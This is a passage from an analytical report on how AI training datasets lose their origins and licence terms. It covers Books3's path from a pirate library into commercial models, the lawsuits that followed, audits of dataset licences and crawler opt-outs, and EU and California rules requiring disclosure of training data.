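In June a second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter. Tobitt reports that the group's lawyers were examining whether Common Crawl's statements about removals amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim would not depend on fair use, which may be why they were considering it. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. That week, in *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) told Common Crawl's users that the organization was improving its opt-out registry, a public list of publishers that do not want CCBot to visit,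 and helping to develop a technical standard for websites to state their preferences about AI.

Common Crawl has been consistent about who is responsible for opt-outs, telling the UK government that the law should protect collecting and archiving public pages and that developers who train on them should check for opt-outs. Only the second part matches European law, which requires a company that copies the archive in the EU to check for opt-outs itself. The archive contains little to prompt that check. According to the News/Media Alliance, the registry is one of 27 links at the foot of Common Crawl's home page, and it contains no instruction to exclude the listed publishers' articles.

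Baack had suggested an easy improvement: require anyone who uses the archive to credit it, so that publishers could at least trace their articles to particular models. Skrenta told Reisner that policing users was not Common Crawl's job: "We're just a bunch of dusty bookshelves." But libraries do not usually give away complete copies, so rules for developers cannot settle the question of Common Crawl's own conduct.

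### How Books3 travelled

In October 2020 Shawn Presser, an independent developer, released the text of 196,640 books under the name Books3. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on two book collections identified only as Books1 and Books2, and Presser wanted everybody else to have something comparable. The books came from Bibliotik, a members-only site for sharing pirated e-books, as Presser openly acknowledged. EleutherAI included Books3 in the Pile two months later. Books3 then passed from the Pile into other datasets, which described it more briefly.

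| Document | Published by | Description of the books |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Books3 | Shawn Presser, October 2020 | All of Bibliotik |
| Paper on the Pile | EleutherAI, December 2020 | A copy of Bibliotik, used without the authors' consent |
| Paper on LLaMA | Meta, February 2023 | The Books3 section of the Pile, "a publicly available dataset" |
| Page for RedPajama | Together AI, April 2023 | Books3, with a pointer to its licence |
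| Announcement of MPT-7B | MosaicML, May 2023 | "RedPajama - Books" |
| Page for SlimPajama | Cerebras, June 2023 | "Books", one part of a cleaned RedPajama |
| Paper on SlimLM | Adobe, 2024 | SlimPajama |

The paper describing the Pile named the pirate site behind Books3 and included a table showing which parts of the collection had their authors' consent. Meta's researchers named Books3 but not the pirate site, though readers could look up Books3. Together AI, a start-up, then built RedPajama as an open copy of Meta's mix of sources, as *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) notes, so it included the books too. RedPajama's page referred readers to the licence of Books3. On Hugging Face that was the MIT licence, a permissive software licence that nobody involved had the right to grant for other people's novels.

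By the time the chain reached Adobe, an engineer would have had to read back through four earlier documents to discover the pirate site. Apart from the licence label, no step involved an outright lie. Each developer described the dataset it had downloaded but not the ones its predecessors had used.

MPT-7B is the clearest commercial case. MosaicML released it three months after LLaMA, which was trained on the same books, and advertised it as a model that businesses could use. Meta had licensed LLaMA for research only.

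### The takedown and the lawsuits

In August 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance persuaded The Eye, the website that hosted Books3, to take it down. Hugging Face disabled its copy and later the book section of RedPajama. By then people had been downloading Books3 for almost three years, and the takedown did not affect their copies or SlimPajama.

That September, Reisner published a search tool in *The Atlantic* that let authors check whether Books3 contained their books. The first suit over the Pile followed in October. It named EleutherAI as well as Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg, but the New York case continued against Bloomberg alone. Later claimants sued the companies directly.

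| Company | Model | Dataset in the complaint | Filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | BloombergGPT | The Pile | October 2023 |
| Nvidia | NeMo Megatron | The Pile | March 2024 |
| Databricks, which had bought MosaicML | MPT | RedPajama | March 2024 |
| Microsoft | Megatron | Nearly 200,000 pirated books | June 2025 |
| Apple | OpenELM | Books3, through RedPajama | September 2025 |
| Salesforce | XGen | The Pile and RedPajama | October 2025 |
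| Adobe | SlimLM | SlimPajama | December 2025 |

These complaints are allegations, but most are well founded in claiming that the companies used the datasets, because the companies' own papers or model pages name them. Whether the purpose was research or commercial is easier to dispute. Apple released OpenELM for researchers and has said that the model does not run any of its products. Bloomberg told *The Atlantic* that it would leave Books3 out of future commercial versions of its model, implying that the existing version was not commercial. The purpose of Meta's Make-A-Video was similarly unclear.

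Authors have also begun to allege that companies went to pirate libraries directly. In January 2026 the authors suing Nvidia added a claim that its staff had contacted Anna's Archive, a very large pirate library, about access to its books. In November two publishers and a group of authors sued the companies behind the Grok chatbot over pirated books, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. No public information links that case to Books3. Such claims fit Judge Alsup's approach in the Anthropic case, where he treated downloading pirated books as a separate wrong from training.

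The Pile also contained YouTube subtitles. In July 2024 the news site Proof News reported that these came from 173,536 videos on more than 48,000 channels, and that Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic and Salesforce had trained models on the Pile. YouTube's terms forbid automated downloading. Anthropic replied that those terms cover direct use of YouTube, which is different from using the Pile, and referred questions about a possible breach to the Pile's makers. Its argument about the terms is respectable in contract law, since Anthropic did not collect the subtitles. The argument also depends on the split between scraper and seller that Andy Baio criticised in 2022.

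### "Laundering" without an exemption

The answer to the first question of the laundering test is no for all of these chains, because the United States has no research exemption for mining. Common Crawl relies on fair use. "The Pile" also argues for fair use, because the dataset was not made for profit and its version of the text was useless as a substitute for reading the originals. Fair use was also the only legal ground Presser had for Books3, where it had to cover books that somebody had already pirated.

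Fair use can still favour a nonprofit, so EleutherAI may have had a better defence for making the Pile than Nvidia had for downloading it. But a company cannot rely on the nonprofit's purpose, because courts look at the company's own, as they did in the cases against Anthropic and Meta. An American company therefore gets much less legal protection from using data collected by a nonprofit than a European company might seem to get from using data collected under a university's exemption.

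In one respect, Books3 fits the comparison with money laundering better than LAION's lists do. It began with pirated books and passed through several hands before appearing in a table of training data simply as "Books". Obscuring its origin this way gives no legal protection, but it can mislead the engineers who choose the data.

The two meanings call for different remedies. Tightening the European research exemption would not have kept any pirated novels out of MPT-7B. A record of origin that stayed with the books from Presser's release onwards might have kept them out, at least at companies that wanted to know where the books came from.

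### Openly licensed text

EleutherAI has since helped build a replacement. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all either in the public domain or under licences that let anyone reuse it for any purpose, even commercially. The collection includes research papers, computer code, government documents, old books and the discussions behind Wikipedia articles.

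The main difficulty was telling real licences from false ones. Anyone can upload a film clip to YouTube and mark it as free to use. The Common Pile v0.1 calls the spread of such false labels "license laundering", a term that also fits what happened to Books3 on Hugging Face. For speech, its makers chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish their own material under an open licence, and transcribed over a million of their videos. For web pages, they searched Common Crawl for Creative Commons notices, checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept 537. On many of the others, the notice applied only to a picture or part of the text. Common Crawl's archive was thus useful to people trying to avoid unlicensed text, which is an argument for keeping it open.

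They then trained two models, called Comma, each with seven billion weights, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. Both performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text using similar amounts of computation. Comma did well on tests of factual knowledge and less well on tests of common sense. The makers suspect that openly licensed text contains too little about hobbies, sport and household jobs, which people mostly discuss on websites that carry no licence.

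*Common Corpus* (2025) reports a similar result with two much smaller models. The collection, by the French company Pleias, contains about two trillion tokens, much of it from scanned documents in several European languages. It hardly overlaps with the usual web data. Its makers checked FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains and found less than 2 per cent of the pages in their own collection.

These experiments show that developers can train a competent language model without unlicensed text, but not that open text is enough for the best commercial models. Llama 1 and 2 date from 2023, and developers now filter web collections of 7 to 15 trillion tokens for models far larger than Comma. Comma's training run of two trillion tokens already had to repeat some sources many times.

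Many open licences, including the one on Wikipedia's text, also require anyone who republishes the work to credit its author. A model that has memorised a passage will normally reproduce it without the credit. A company that trains on the Common Pile can account for where its text came from, but if its chatbot repeats a long passage word for word, the author may still have a claim.

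## Large audits of dataset licences and origins

By the time Adobe trained a model on the pirated novels in Books3, the dataset's page described them only as "Books". One case cannot show how often datasets lose their conditions of use, so several research groups have tried to measure this since 2020. Some compare the licence label on a dataset with the terms its makers set. Others trace thousands of datasets to the models and software that use them, or check which websites now refuse AI crawlers. Many of their percentages are alarming, but most measure something other than data laundering in the strict sense.

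### Face datasets after their withdrawal

Researchers first noticed the problem in datasets of photographs of people. According to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), 69 per cent of the images in MegaFace, a face recognition dataset, had Creative Commons licences that prohibited commercial use. Papers citing MegaFace show that companies obtained it anyway. Dataset makers often asked that their data not be used commercially, but could not enforce this once others had the files.

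*Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite three datasets of faces or people: Labeled Faces in the Wild, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. The makers of the last two had withdrawn them. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of LAION-400M, cites this work as evidence that researchers used withdrawn datasets hundreds of times in papers published months after the withdrawal.

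Peng and colleagues blamed unclear licences, poor management and the many datasets and models derived from an original. Narayanan reported in a Princeton CITP blog post, *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, that at least 20 newer datasets incorporate Labeled Faces in the Wild. Withdrawing the original does not remove its photographs from the newer ones.

*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, whereas an earlier study had found 21. The drop may partly reflect a weaker search method. Searching GitHub by dataset name found no such projects, so the researchers turned to Google. Neither search would find a project that uses a derived dataset under another name.

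These studies examined datasets already known to have problems, so their figures are weak evidence about ordinary datasets. The studies also relied mostly on academic papers and public code, which seldom show what companies use in their products.

### Missing and wrong licence labels

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a broader audit, in which a group of lawyers and machine learning researchers examined 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used collections. Developers use these datasets late in training to teach a language model to follow instructions.

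For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence they could find on GitHub, Hugging Face and the index Papers with Code, and in the original paper. They kept only licences that the makers had applied to the data, not to the accompanying code. They then sorted the datasets by permitted use (commercial, non-commercial, academic only or unspecified). If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest terms.

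The three websites showed no licence for 69 to 72 per cent of the datasets. The manual search reduced this to 30 per cent. More than half of the datasets with no licence shown therefore did have one, but whoever listed the dataset had not recorded it. Many wrong labels arose because people had copied the software's licence onto the data.

Mahari and colleagues also report that 27 per cent of Hugging Face labels were too permissive. That figure includes restricted datasets with no label, and datasets with no known licence that were labelled as open to commercial use. Their detailed results list 432 datasets whose makers had restricted them to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face labelled 122 of these as open to commercial use and showed no licence for another 217. A company relying on the site's labels would therefore have been misled about the restrictions on 7 per cent of the sample.

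Even that number includes some doubtful cases. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its output to build competing models, and Mahari and colleagues classified datasets of such output as non-commercial. They acknowledge that these terms are a contract and may not bind someone who only downloads the dataset. They also point out that a dataset's licence has force only if its makers own some copyright in it, and many makers only arranged text that other people had written.

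Companies have reason to want the restricted data. The non-commercial datasets covered more tasks, topics and sources than the commercial ones, and 61 per cent of the datasets released in 2023 were restricted, compared with an average of 20 per cent in earlier years. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) later applied similar categories to speech and video.

### Tracing one dataset through its sources

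A correct label still records only what the latest publisher declared. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, built a program at the company laboratory LG AI Research that traces a dataset's lineage, meaning the chain of sources from which it descends. The program works in five steps:

1. It opens the dataset's web page and identifies the dataset's name and type.
2. It searches for the licence terms and lists everything the makers used directly, including other datasets, websites, AI models and software.
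3. It repeats the search for each of these sources, and for their sources, until it finds no more.
4. It gives every item in the resulting tree a score from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk) on criteria such as the right to modify the data, and combines the scores into a class. Class A generally allows commercial use, class B allows internal research, and class C allows no use at all.
5. It scores the original dataset again, using the lowest score found anywhere in the tree for each criterion.

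The final score is the sum over all criteria *c* of *w*(*c*) × min *R*(*c*, *d*), where *w*(*c*) is the criterion's weight, *R*(*c*, *d*) is the score of item *d* on it, and the minimum covers the dataset and all its ancestors. If a dataset scores 5 on the right to modify the data and one ancestor scores 1, the dataset gets 1 on that criterion.

Kim and colleagues use UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers, as their example. Its Hugging Face page lists the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and the dataset rates class A when considered alone. The program then found that UltraFeedback's makers had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and other collections of chatbot conversations, including UltraChat and ShareGPT. It traced the data further back to C4 and Common Crawl. GPT-4 and Common Crawl both rated C-2, the lowest class, so UltraFeedback fell to C-2 as well.

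The objection to GPT-4 comes from OpenAI's contract terms, while the objection to Common Crawl is that website owners never licensed their pages. Copying those pages may still be lawful under fair use in the United States, the general mining exception in the EU or Article 30-4 in Japan. Kim and colleagues allow for such exceptions by giving data an intermediate class when its licence is unclear. They do not establish which exception a collector relied on, or whether a particular company could rely on it too. A developer in Japan could probably copy much of the material that the program classifies as unusable.

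The team started from 3,612 datasets, mostly among the most downloaded on Hugging Face. Including all their sources, there were 17,429 items, of which 5,534 had sources of their own. One chain of sources was 16 levels deep. Of the 5,534, 2,852 were datasets whose own terms allowed commercial use, but only 605 of these (21 per cent) still passed after the program examined their sources. The other 2,247 may still be lawful to use, because the program fails a dataset for a single doubtful ancestor.

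In a test on 216 datasets, the program's lists of sources overlapped by 81 per cent with a reference list that five legal experts had agreed on. Lawyers working alone reached 64 per cent and took 40 minutes per dataset, while the program took 53 seconds. An error can still spread to every dataset further down the tree, and the scoring treats all the collected information as equally certain. LG AI Research's *About NEXUS* states that attorneys also check the findings but that the company cannot guarantee their accuracy.

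### From datasets to models and applications

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), a group at Queen's University in Canada, traced licence labels from datasets into models and then into software. They collected the labels of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, then searched GitHub for code that loads any of 9,112 popular models and found 136,375 software projects. The two licences on a link contradicted each other, which the study counted as a violation, in 17.5 per cent of links from datasets to models and 35.5 per cent of links from models to applications.

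These rates depend heavily on the rules for deciding which licences conflict. When the team applied an earlier study's rules to the same links, the rates fell to 1.4 and 1.1 per cent. Under the European Commission's rules, they were 12.1 and 3.2 per cent. The team's own rules include special AI licences, which ban uses such as surveillance and must accompany the model. Those licences account for 85 per cent of the violations between models and applications, and have little to do with research data. Releasing an application's code under the MIT licence does not necessarily relicense a model that the application downloads when it starts.

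The study's most relevant result for research data is that in 4,387 of the 79,667 links from datasets to models (5.5 per cent), the dataset had a non-commercial licence and the model a permissive one. These models were not necessarily sold, and universities could have released some of them.

A later study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 complete chains from dataset to model to application. In 62.3 per cent of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three declared a licence, 95.1 per cent of permissive licences were kept through to the application, but for every restrictive type the share was below 7 per cent. None of the 89 models trained on wukong100m, a dataset that forbids commercial use, kept that restriction. These figures suggest that the stricter licence *Multimodal datasets* recommended for LAION-400M would have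 achieved little by itself.

These percentages count chains, so a popular dataset counts thousands of times. Almost a third of the chains whose datasets require users to share adaptations under the same terms start with Wikipedia's text. The top tenth of unlicensed datasets also accounts for 89.5 per cent of the cases where a model has a definite licence but its training dataset has none, so clarifying the licences of a few hundred datasets or fewer would fix most of these cases.

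The studies also disagree about what it means when a dataset has no licence. Jewitt and colleagues assume that the dataset's makers keep all their rights. Mahari and colleagues think companies can often use such data, depending on the country and how much risk they accept. The first view is closer to copyright law, which does not treat the lack of a licence as permission. But if the makers only collected other people's writing, the main question is whether those writers gave permission.

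Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether permissively licensed datasets include the licence text, as such licences require. Of 1,015 datasets, 96.5 per cent did not. This is mostly a documentation failure, since someone who labels a dataset MIT presumably means to let others reuse it. A more important finding is that developers declare a training dataset for only 7.1 per cent of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face. All the chain studies cover only that minority, and nobody knows whether developers who declare nothing treat licences better or worse. The studies also leave out models that companies keep on their own servers.

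Licences also change when developers adapt one model into another. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts certain uses. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), developers who replace that licence on an adapted model most often switch to Apache or MIT, which have no such restrictions.

Developers can apply a dataset's non-commercial restriction to the models they train on it. Nvidia released NV-Embed-v2, a text-search model, for non-commercial use only, and an employee explained publicly that the company had trained it on non-commercial datasets. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) identifies the likely source as MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset meant for non-commercial research. The model's page directs commercial customers to a separately licensed, paid Nvidia service.

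### Opt-outs between the crawl and the reuse

Licence audits do not cover websites whose owners object to AI training. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied 14,000 web domains that supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three collections filtered from Common Crawl's archive. They used copies saved by the Internet Archive to reconstruct each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

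The share of text from sites that fully blocked at least one of the main AI or archive crawlers rose from about 1 per cent to between 5 and 7 per cent in a single year. Among the sites that supplied the most text, the share rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent. Terms of service restricted even more, 45 to 55 per cent of the text.

C4's pages date from April 2019 and most of the blocks appeared after mid-2023, so these figures do not show that the original copying ignored anyone's wishes. But a company that downloads C4 in the EU today has to respect current opt-outs. If robots.txt is a valid form of opt-out, as Advocate General Szpunar thinks, the figures roughly indicate how much of an old dataset some companies could no longer lawfully mine in the EU.

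The breakdown by crawler comes closest to measuring how much text a company can gain through a nonprofit intermediary. Among C4's largest sources, sites holding 25.9 per cent of the text blocked OpenAI's crawlers, and sites holding 13.3 per cent blocked Common Crawl's. At least 12.6 per cent of the text was therefore on sites that blocked OpenAI but not Common Crawl, and OpenAI could download later copies of those pages from Common Crawl. The audit does not show whether it did. Some site owners may have meant to block both crawlers and forgotten one.

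The gap is smaller when researchers count sites instead of text. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found in August and September 2025 that 10.6 per cent of the million most popular sites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler and 9.5 per cent blocked Common Crawl's. A quarter of the thousand most popular sites blocked OpenAI's crawler.

*How Do Data Owners Say No* (2025) examined CommonPool, a list of pictures and captions drawn from Common Crawl. It found 353,000 robots.txt files that name Common Crawl's crawler, although that crawler obeys such files. The paper attributes this to owners adding the rule after Common Crawl had saved their pages, which is plausible but remains a hypothesis until somebody checks when the rules were added. A rule that names only Common Crawl's crawler doesn't apply to other programs that people now use to download the listed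 pictures.

A robots.txt file may not express the site owner's choice. According to *Who sets the consent signal* (2026), earlier research estimated that publishing or search-optimisation software generates at least 10 per cent of these files. The same research found TDMRep, a format for reserving data mining rights, on only 45 web hosts.

### Lost labels, broken licences and copyright infringement

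The audits mix lost labels, licence breaches and copyright infringement. A label is lost when a condition no longer appears beside the data. Someone breaches a licence by doing what it forbids or not doing what it requires. Copyright infringement means copying a protected work without permission or an exception.

A lost licence label, copyright infringement and a breach of licence can each occur without the others. Suppose a Japanese company trains a model on photographs under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, taken from a page that no longer mentions the licence. The label is lost, but Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act probably allows the copying without permission. If so, the company has neither infringed copyright nor broken the licence, which applies only where a user needs permission. Books3 is the reverse case, since its MIT label was intact but never gave valid permission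 to copy the books.

| Result | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 122 restricted datasets labelled commercial on Hugging Face (Mahari and colleagues) | Wrong labels | Whether a company relied on them |
| 605 of 2,852 datasets pass (Kim and colleagues) | All three, combined into one risk score | Which problem made each dataset fail |
| 5.5% of links lead from non-commercial data to a permissive model (Jewitt and colleagues, 2025) | Lost labels and possible breaches of licence | Whether the licence binds the model, and whether anyone sold it |
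| 12.6% or more of the text from C4's largest sources refuses OpenAI but admits Common Crawl (Longpre and colleagues) | Possible ways around an opt-out | Whether OpenAI took the text from the archive |

Copyright infringement is the hardest to count because whether copying infringes depends on the country, the date and who is copying. The two 2026 studies by Jewitt and colleagues examine labels and licence files. *Permissive-Washing* states that it does not decide whether a dataset's licence binds a particular model.

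### How to measure abuse of a research exemption

None of these audits records the legal ground on which the first collector copied a work, so none proves that anybody abused a research exemption. A study that did so would need three facts about each work:

- A research body copied it in a country with a research exemption, and no other exception covered that copying.
- When the company made its own copy, a valid opt-out or a lack of lawful access barred it from the general exception.
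- The company did copy the work, in a country where those limits applied.

Researchers could already estimate part of this for LAION-5B, because LAION claims the German exemption and published its list of links. They could draw 10,000 links at random and use archived robots.txt files and terms of service to check which pictures had an opt-out in 2021, when LAION downloaded them, and in 2022, when developers trained Stable Diffusion. If 10 per cent of the sample had an opt-out, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points, and the estimate for the full dataset would be between 550 and 620 million pictures.

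This would show how many pictures only a research body could have copied under EU law. It would not show which ones a company downloaded or where, information that is in the company's own records. The location is known for Stable Diffusion, since its developers trained it in the United States.

Website owners could test whether text collected for research reaches commercial models. A newspaper could give a research crawler a version of each article with a few distinctive phrases, and block the crawlers of AI companies. If a commercial model later reproduced those phrases, the company would probably have obtained the text through the research collection. The test would miss any article that the model had not memorised.

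## What developers must disclose about their training data

The EU's AI Act has required companies to publish summaries of their training data since August 2025, and California law has done so since January 2026. Readers can sometimes learn from these summaries that a company trained on a research dataset, but neither law requires the company to disclose the legal basis on which the dataset was first collected.

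### The duties in the AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which other firms can build into many different products. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text of two copyright duties. Under point (c), a provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and must use state-of-the-art technology to identify and respect opt-outs. Point (c) does not limit this to data the provider collected itself. Under point (d), the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

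The European Commission published the template in July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The template covers all stages of training, and the detail a provider must give depends on where the data came from.

| Source of the data | What the provider must report |
|---|---|
| Free public dataset with more than 3% of the public data of its type (text, image, audio or video) | Name and link |
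| Smaller public datasets | General description |
| Data licensed from rightholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of data |
| Other private datasets from third parties | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Data that the provider crawled, or had crawled | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, kinds of website, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |

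Small firms may list 5 per cent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

Because the threshold for naming a public dataset is a percentage, a company that uses more data can leave larger datasets unnamed. WebVid-10M, the Oxford list that Meta used, covers about 52,000 hours of video, so a company could leave it unnamed if its public video totaled more than about 1.7 million hours. For text, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026), a public research project, reports 17 trillion tokens from public datasets for its model Apertus 1.5. At that scale, only a dataset of more than 510 billion tokens would need to be named. Books3 is far smaller, at about 26 billion tokens if its 196,640 books average 100,000 words.

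The rule for private datasets leaves a larger gap. If a German university gives a software company a million journal articles that it copied under the research exemption, the university breaks the German rules on sharing, and the company has no licence. But if nobody outside the two organisations knows about the transfer, the company only has to describe the articles in general terms.

A link dataset can also go unreported. A company that downloads pictures from the addresses on LAION's list has both used a public dataset and crawled the web. The Commission tells providers to report a dataset that fits several categories only in the most relevant one. The company could argue that the most relevant category is crawled data, and list the websites without mentioning LAION.

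### Dates, fines and the changes of 2026

The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, and may omit information if they explain that it is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve. Most of the models in the documented cases, such as Stable Diffusion and MPT-7B, have the later deadline if their developers still offer them.

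The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

EU legislators amended the Act in 2026, but the changes mostly concern other duties. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the amended text of 27 July 2026, still lists the copyright policy and the training summary among providers' obligations.

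The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. A photographer or publisher can therefore complain to the regulator about a missing or empty summary without going to court. However, the Commission will not check whether a provider trained on a particular work.

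### Who does not have to report

Article 53 applies to model providers, so a university or nonprofit that publishes a dataset has no duty under it, however many companies train on the data. LAION does not have to record which pictures carried an opt-out, and Common Crawl does not have to attach its list of objecting publishers to the archive. Because the rules do not cover the people who know most about how a dataset was made, the company that must report may know little about it beyond its name.

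The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act also does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research. Under these rules, Meta and Apple would not have had to publish summaries of the training data for Make-A-Video and STIV, the video generators known from their research papers.

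The exclusion ends when somebody puts the model on the EU market. Developers who release the weights for free must still have a copyright policy and publish a training data summary, because the Act's relief for open-source models does not cover either. Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs has published a summary for a model in the PLLuM family, whose developers relied on a research exception.

Under the Commission's notice, a company that further trains a model already on the EU market reports only the data it added and links to the original summary. If this relief also covered unreleased models, a research model's data could stay hidden because the model never had a summary. A company that bought unreleased weights from a university and sold them would be the first to market the model, so it would apparently have to describe the university's training data as well.

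The disclosure rules do not cover models that perform a single task, so a firm could train face recognition software on one of the withdrawn face datasets without mentioning it in any summary.

### What the Code of Practice dropped

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The law firm Paul, Weiss dates the final version to 10 July 2025, two weeks before the template.

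The third draft, from March 2025, would have committed signatories to make reasonable efforts to find out whether datasets they had not crawled themselves were collected by crawlers that followed robots.txt. The final copyright chapter has no such commitment. Signatories promise to keep a copyright policy, respect opt-outs and technical barriers when they crawl the web, reduce infringing output, and accept complaints.

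Rightholders had found even the draft too weak. On 28 March 2025 Fortune (2025) reported a joint statement in which major copyright holders complained that the draft "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" to people trying to enforce their rights against AI companies' crawlers. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology firms, had objected that the draft's copyright and transparency duties went too far. The final text gave the technology industry what it wanted on datasets from third parties.

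This omission matters most for a company that gets all its web data from others. It can sign the code without making any specific promise about how others collected that data. The law still requires it to have a copyright policy, but it can keep that policy private. The summary template retains a small part of the dropped commitment, since providers must describe how they respected opt-outs and, "as applicable", how their dataset suppliers did.

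### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it applies to generative AI systems made available since January 2022 and requires developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets covering 12 categories. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists some of the required information, including data sources, collection dates, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted works or personal information. A developer can disclose all of this without stating whether a university collected the works under an exemption that the developer could not have used.

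xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" and that forcing companies to describe them destroys trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The professional association IAPP lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the U.S. Constitution.

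In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during xAI's lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him faulting xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The law firm Jones Walker points out that he decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law is constitutional. xAI has appealed.

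The argument about secrecy is hard to reconcile with what companies have published so far. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic as broad descriptions without details of particular datasets. Such descriptions would not let a competitor rebuild a dataset or an author find out whether a company had used a certain book.

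### The summaries published in Europe

The largest companies were slow to publish summaries using the EU template. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began with only a brief account of its data, and Google released Gemini 3 that November with a similarly brief one. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla had found four summaries by January 2026, plus a similar document from Microsoft (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI had published none.

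Blankvoort and colleagues broke the template down into 242 checks, some for transparency, such as whether an answer is clear and complete, and the rest for usefulness, such as how easy the document is to find and understand. Apertus scored 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness, while Microsoft's document on its Phi-4 model scored 33 and 25 per cent. Where the template required Microsoft to report whether it had used public data, the company wrote that it follows all laws on personal information.

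Enforcement led developers to publish more summaries, but not much more detail. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group behind the study, counted 39 by 7 August 2026 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80, along with 46 models that the lab thought still needed one. In August, the lab typically graded the summaries C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most providers named Common Crawl but not which of its periodic crawls they had used, so nobody could look up the pages. None had listed the websites they crawled, although the template requires it.

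By December the best grades had gone to smaller developers that build on open data, such as the French company Pleias, which made the Common Corpus. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The grades measure how well a company filled in the form, and the lab cannot check whether the answers are true. The lab can also be generous. In its assessment of *FLUX.3* (2026), it gave full marks to a section on public datasets in which the company named only one dataset.

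### Looking for a research dataset in three summaries

Black Forest Labs, founded by some of the developers of Stable Diffusion, released the image and video generator FLUX 3 on 16 July 2026. Its summary of the training data, *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), is dated 1 August, although the European Commission requires publication by the time the model is released.

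The company reports training FLUX 3 on public datasets of text, images and video, but it entered "N/a" under "large" datasets. This can be correct only if it used at least 34 public datasets of each type, because with 33 or fewer the largest would exceed the 3 per cent threshold. The company names one example, a video collection that another company published under a permissive licence. The other datasets came from sources that include repositories of "publicly available scientific research". A reader can infer from this that FLUX 3 was trained on research data, but a photographer cannot find out whether that data included LAION's list.

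Black Forest Labs's only statement about opt-outs is that its suppliers "implement a variety of measures to comply with applicable laws". A university that had lawfully ignored every opt-out under the research exemption could truthfully say the same, so the statement does not rule out the one case in which a company's data would be laundered in the strict sense. Black Forest Labs signed the Code of Practice but reports that it used no crawlers, so the code's promises about crawling do not apply to any of this data.

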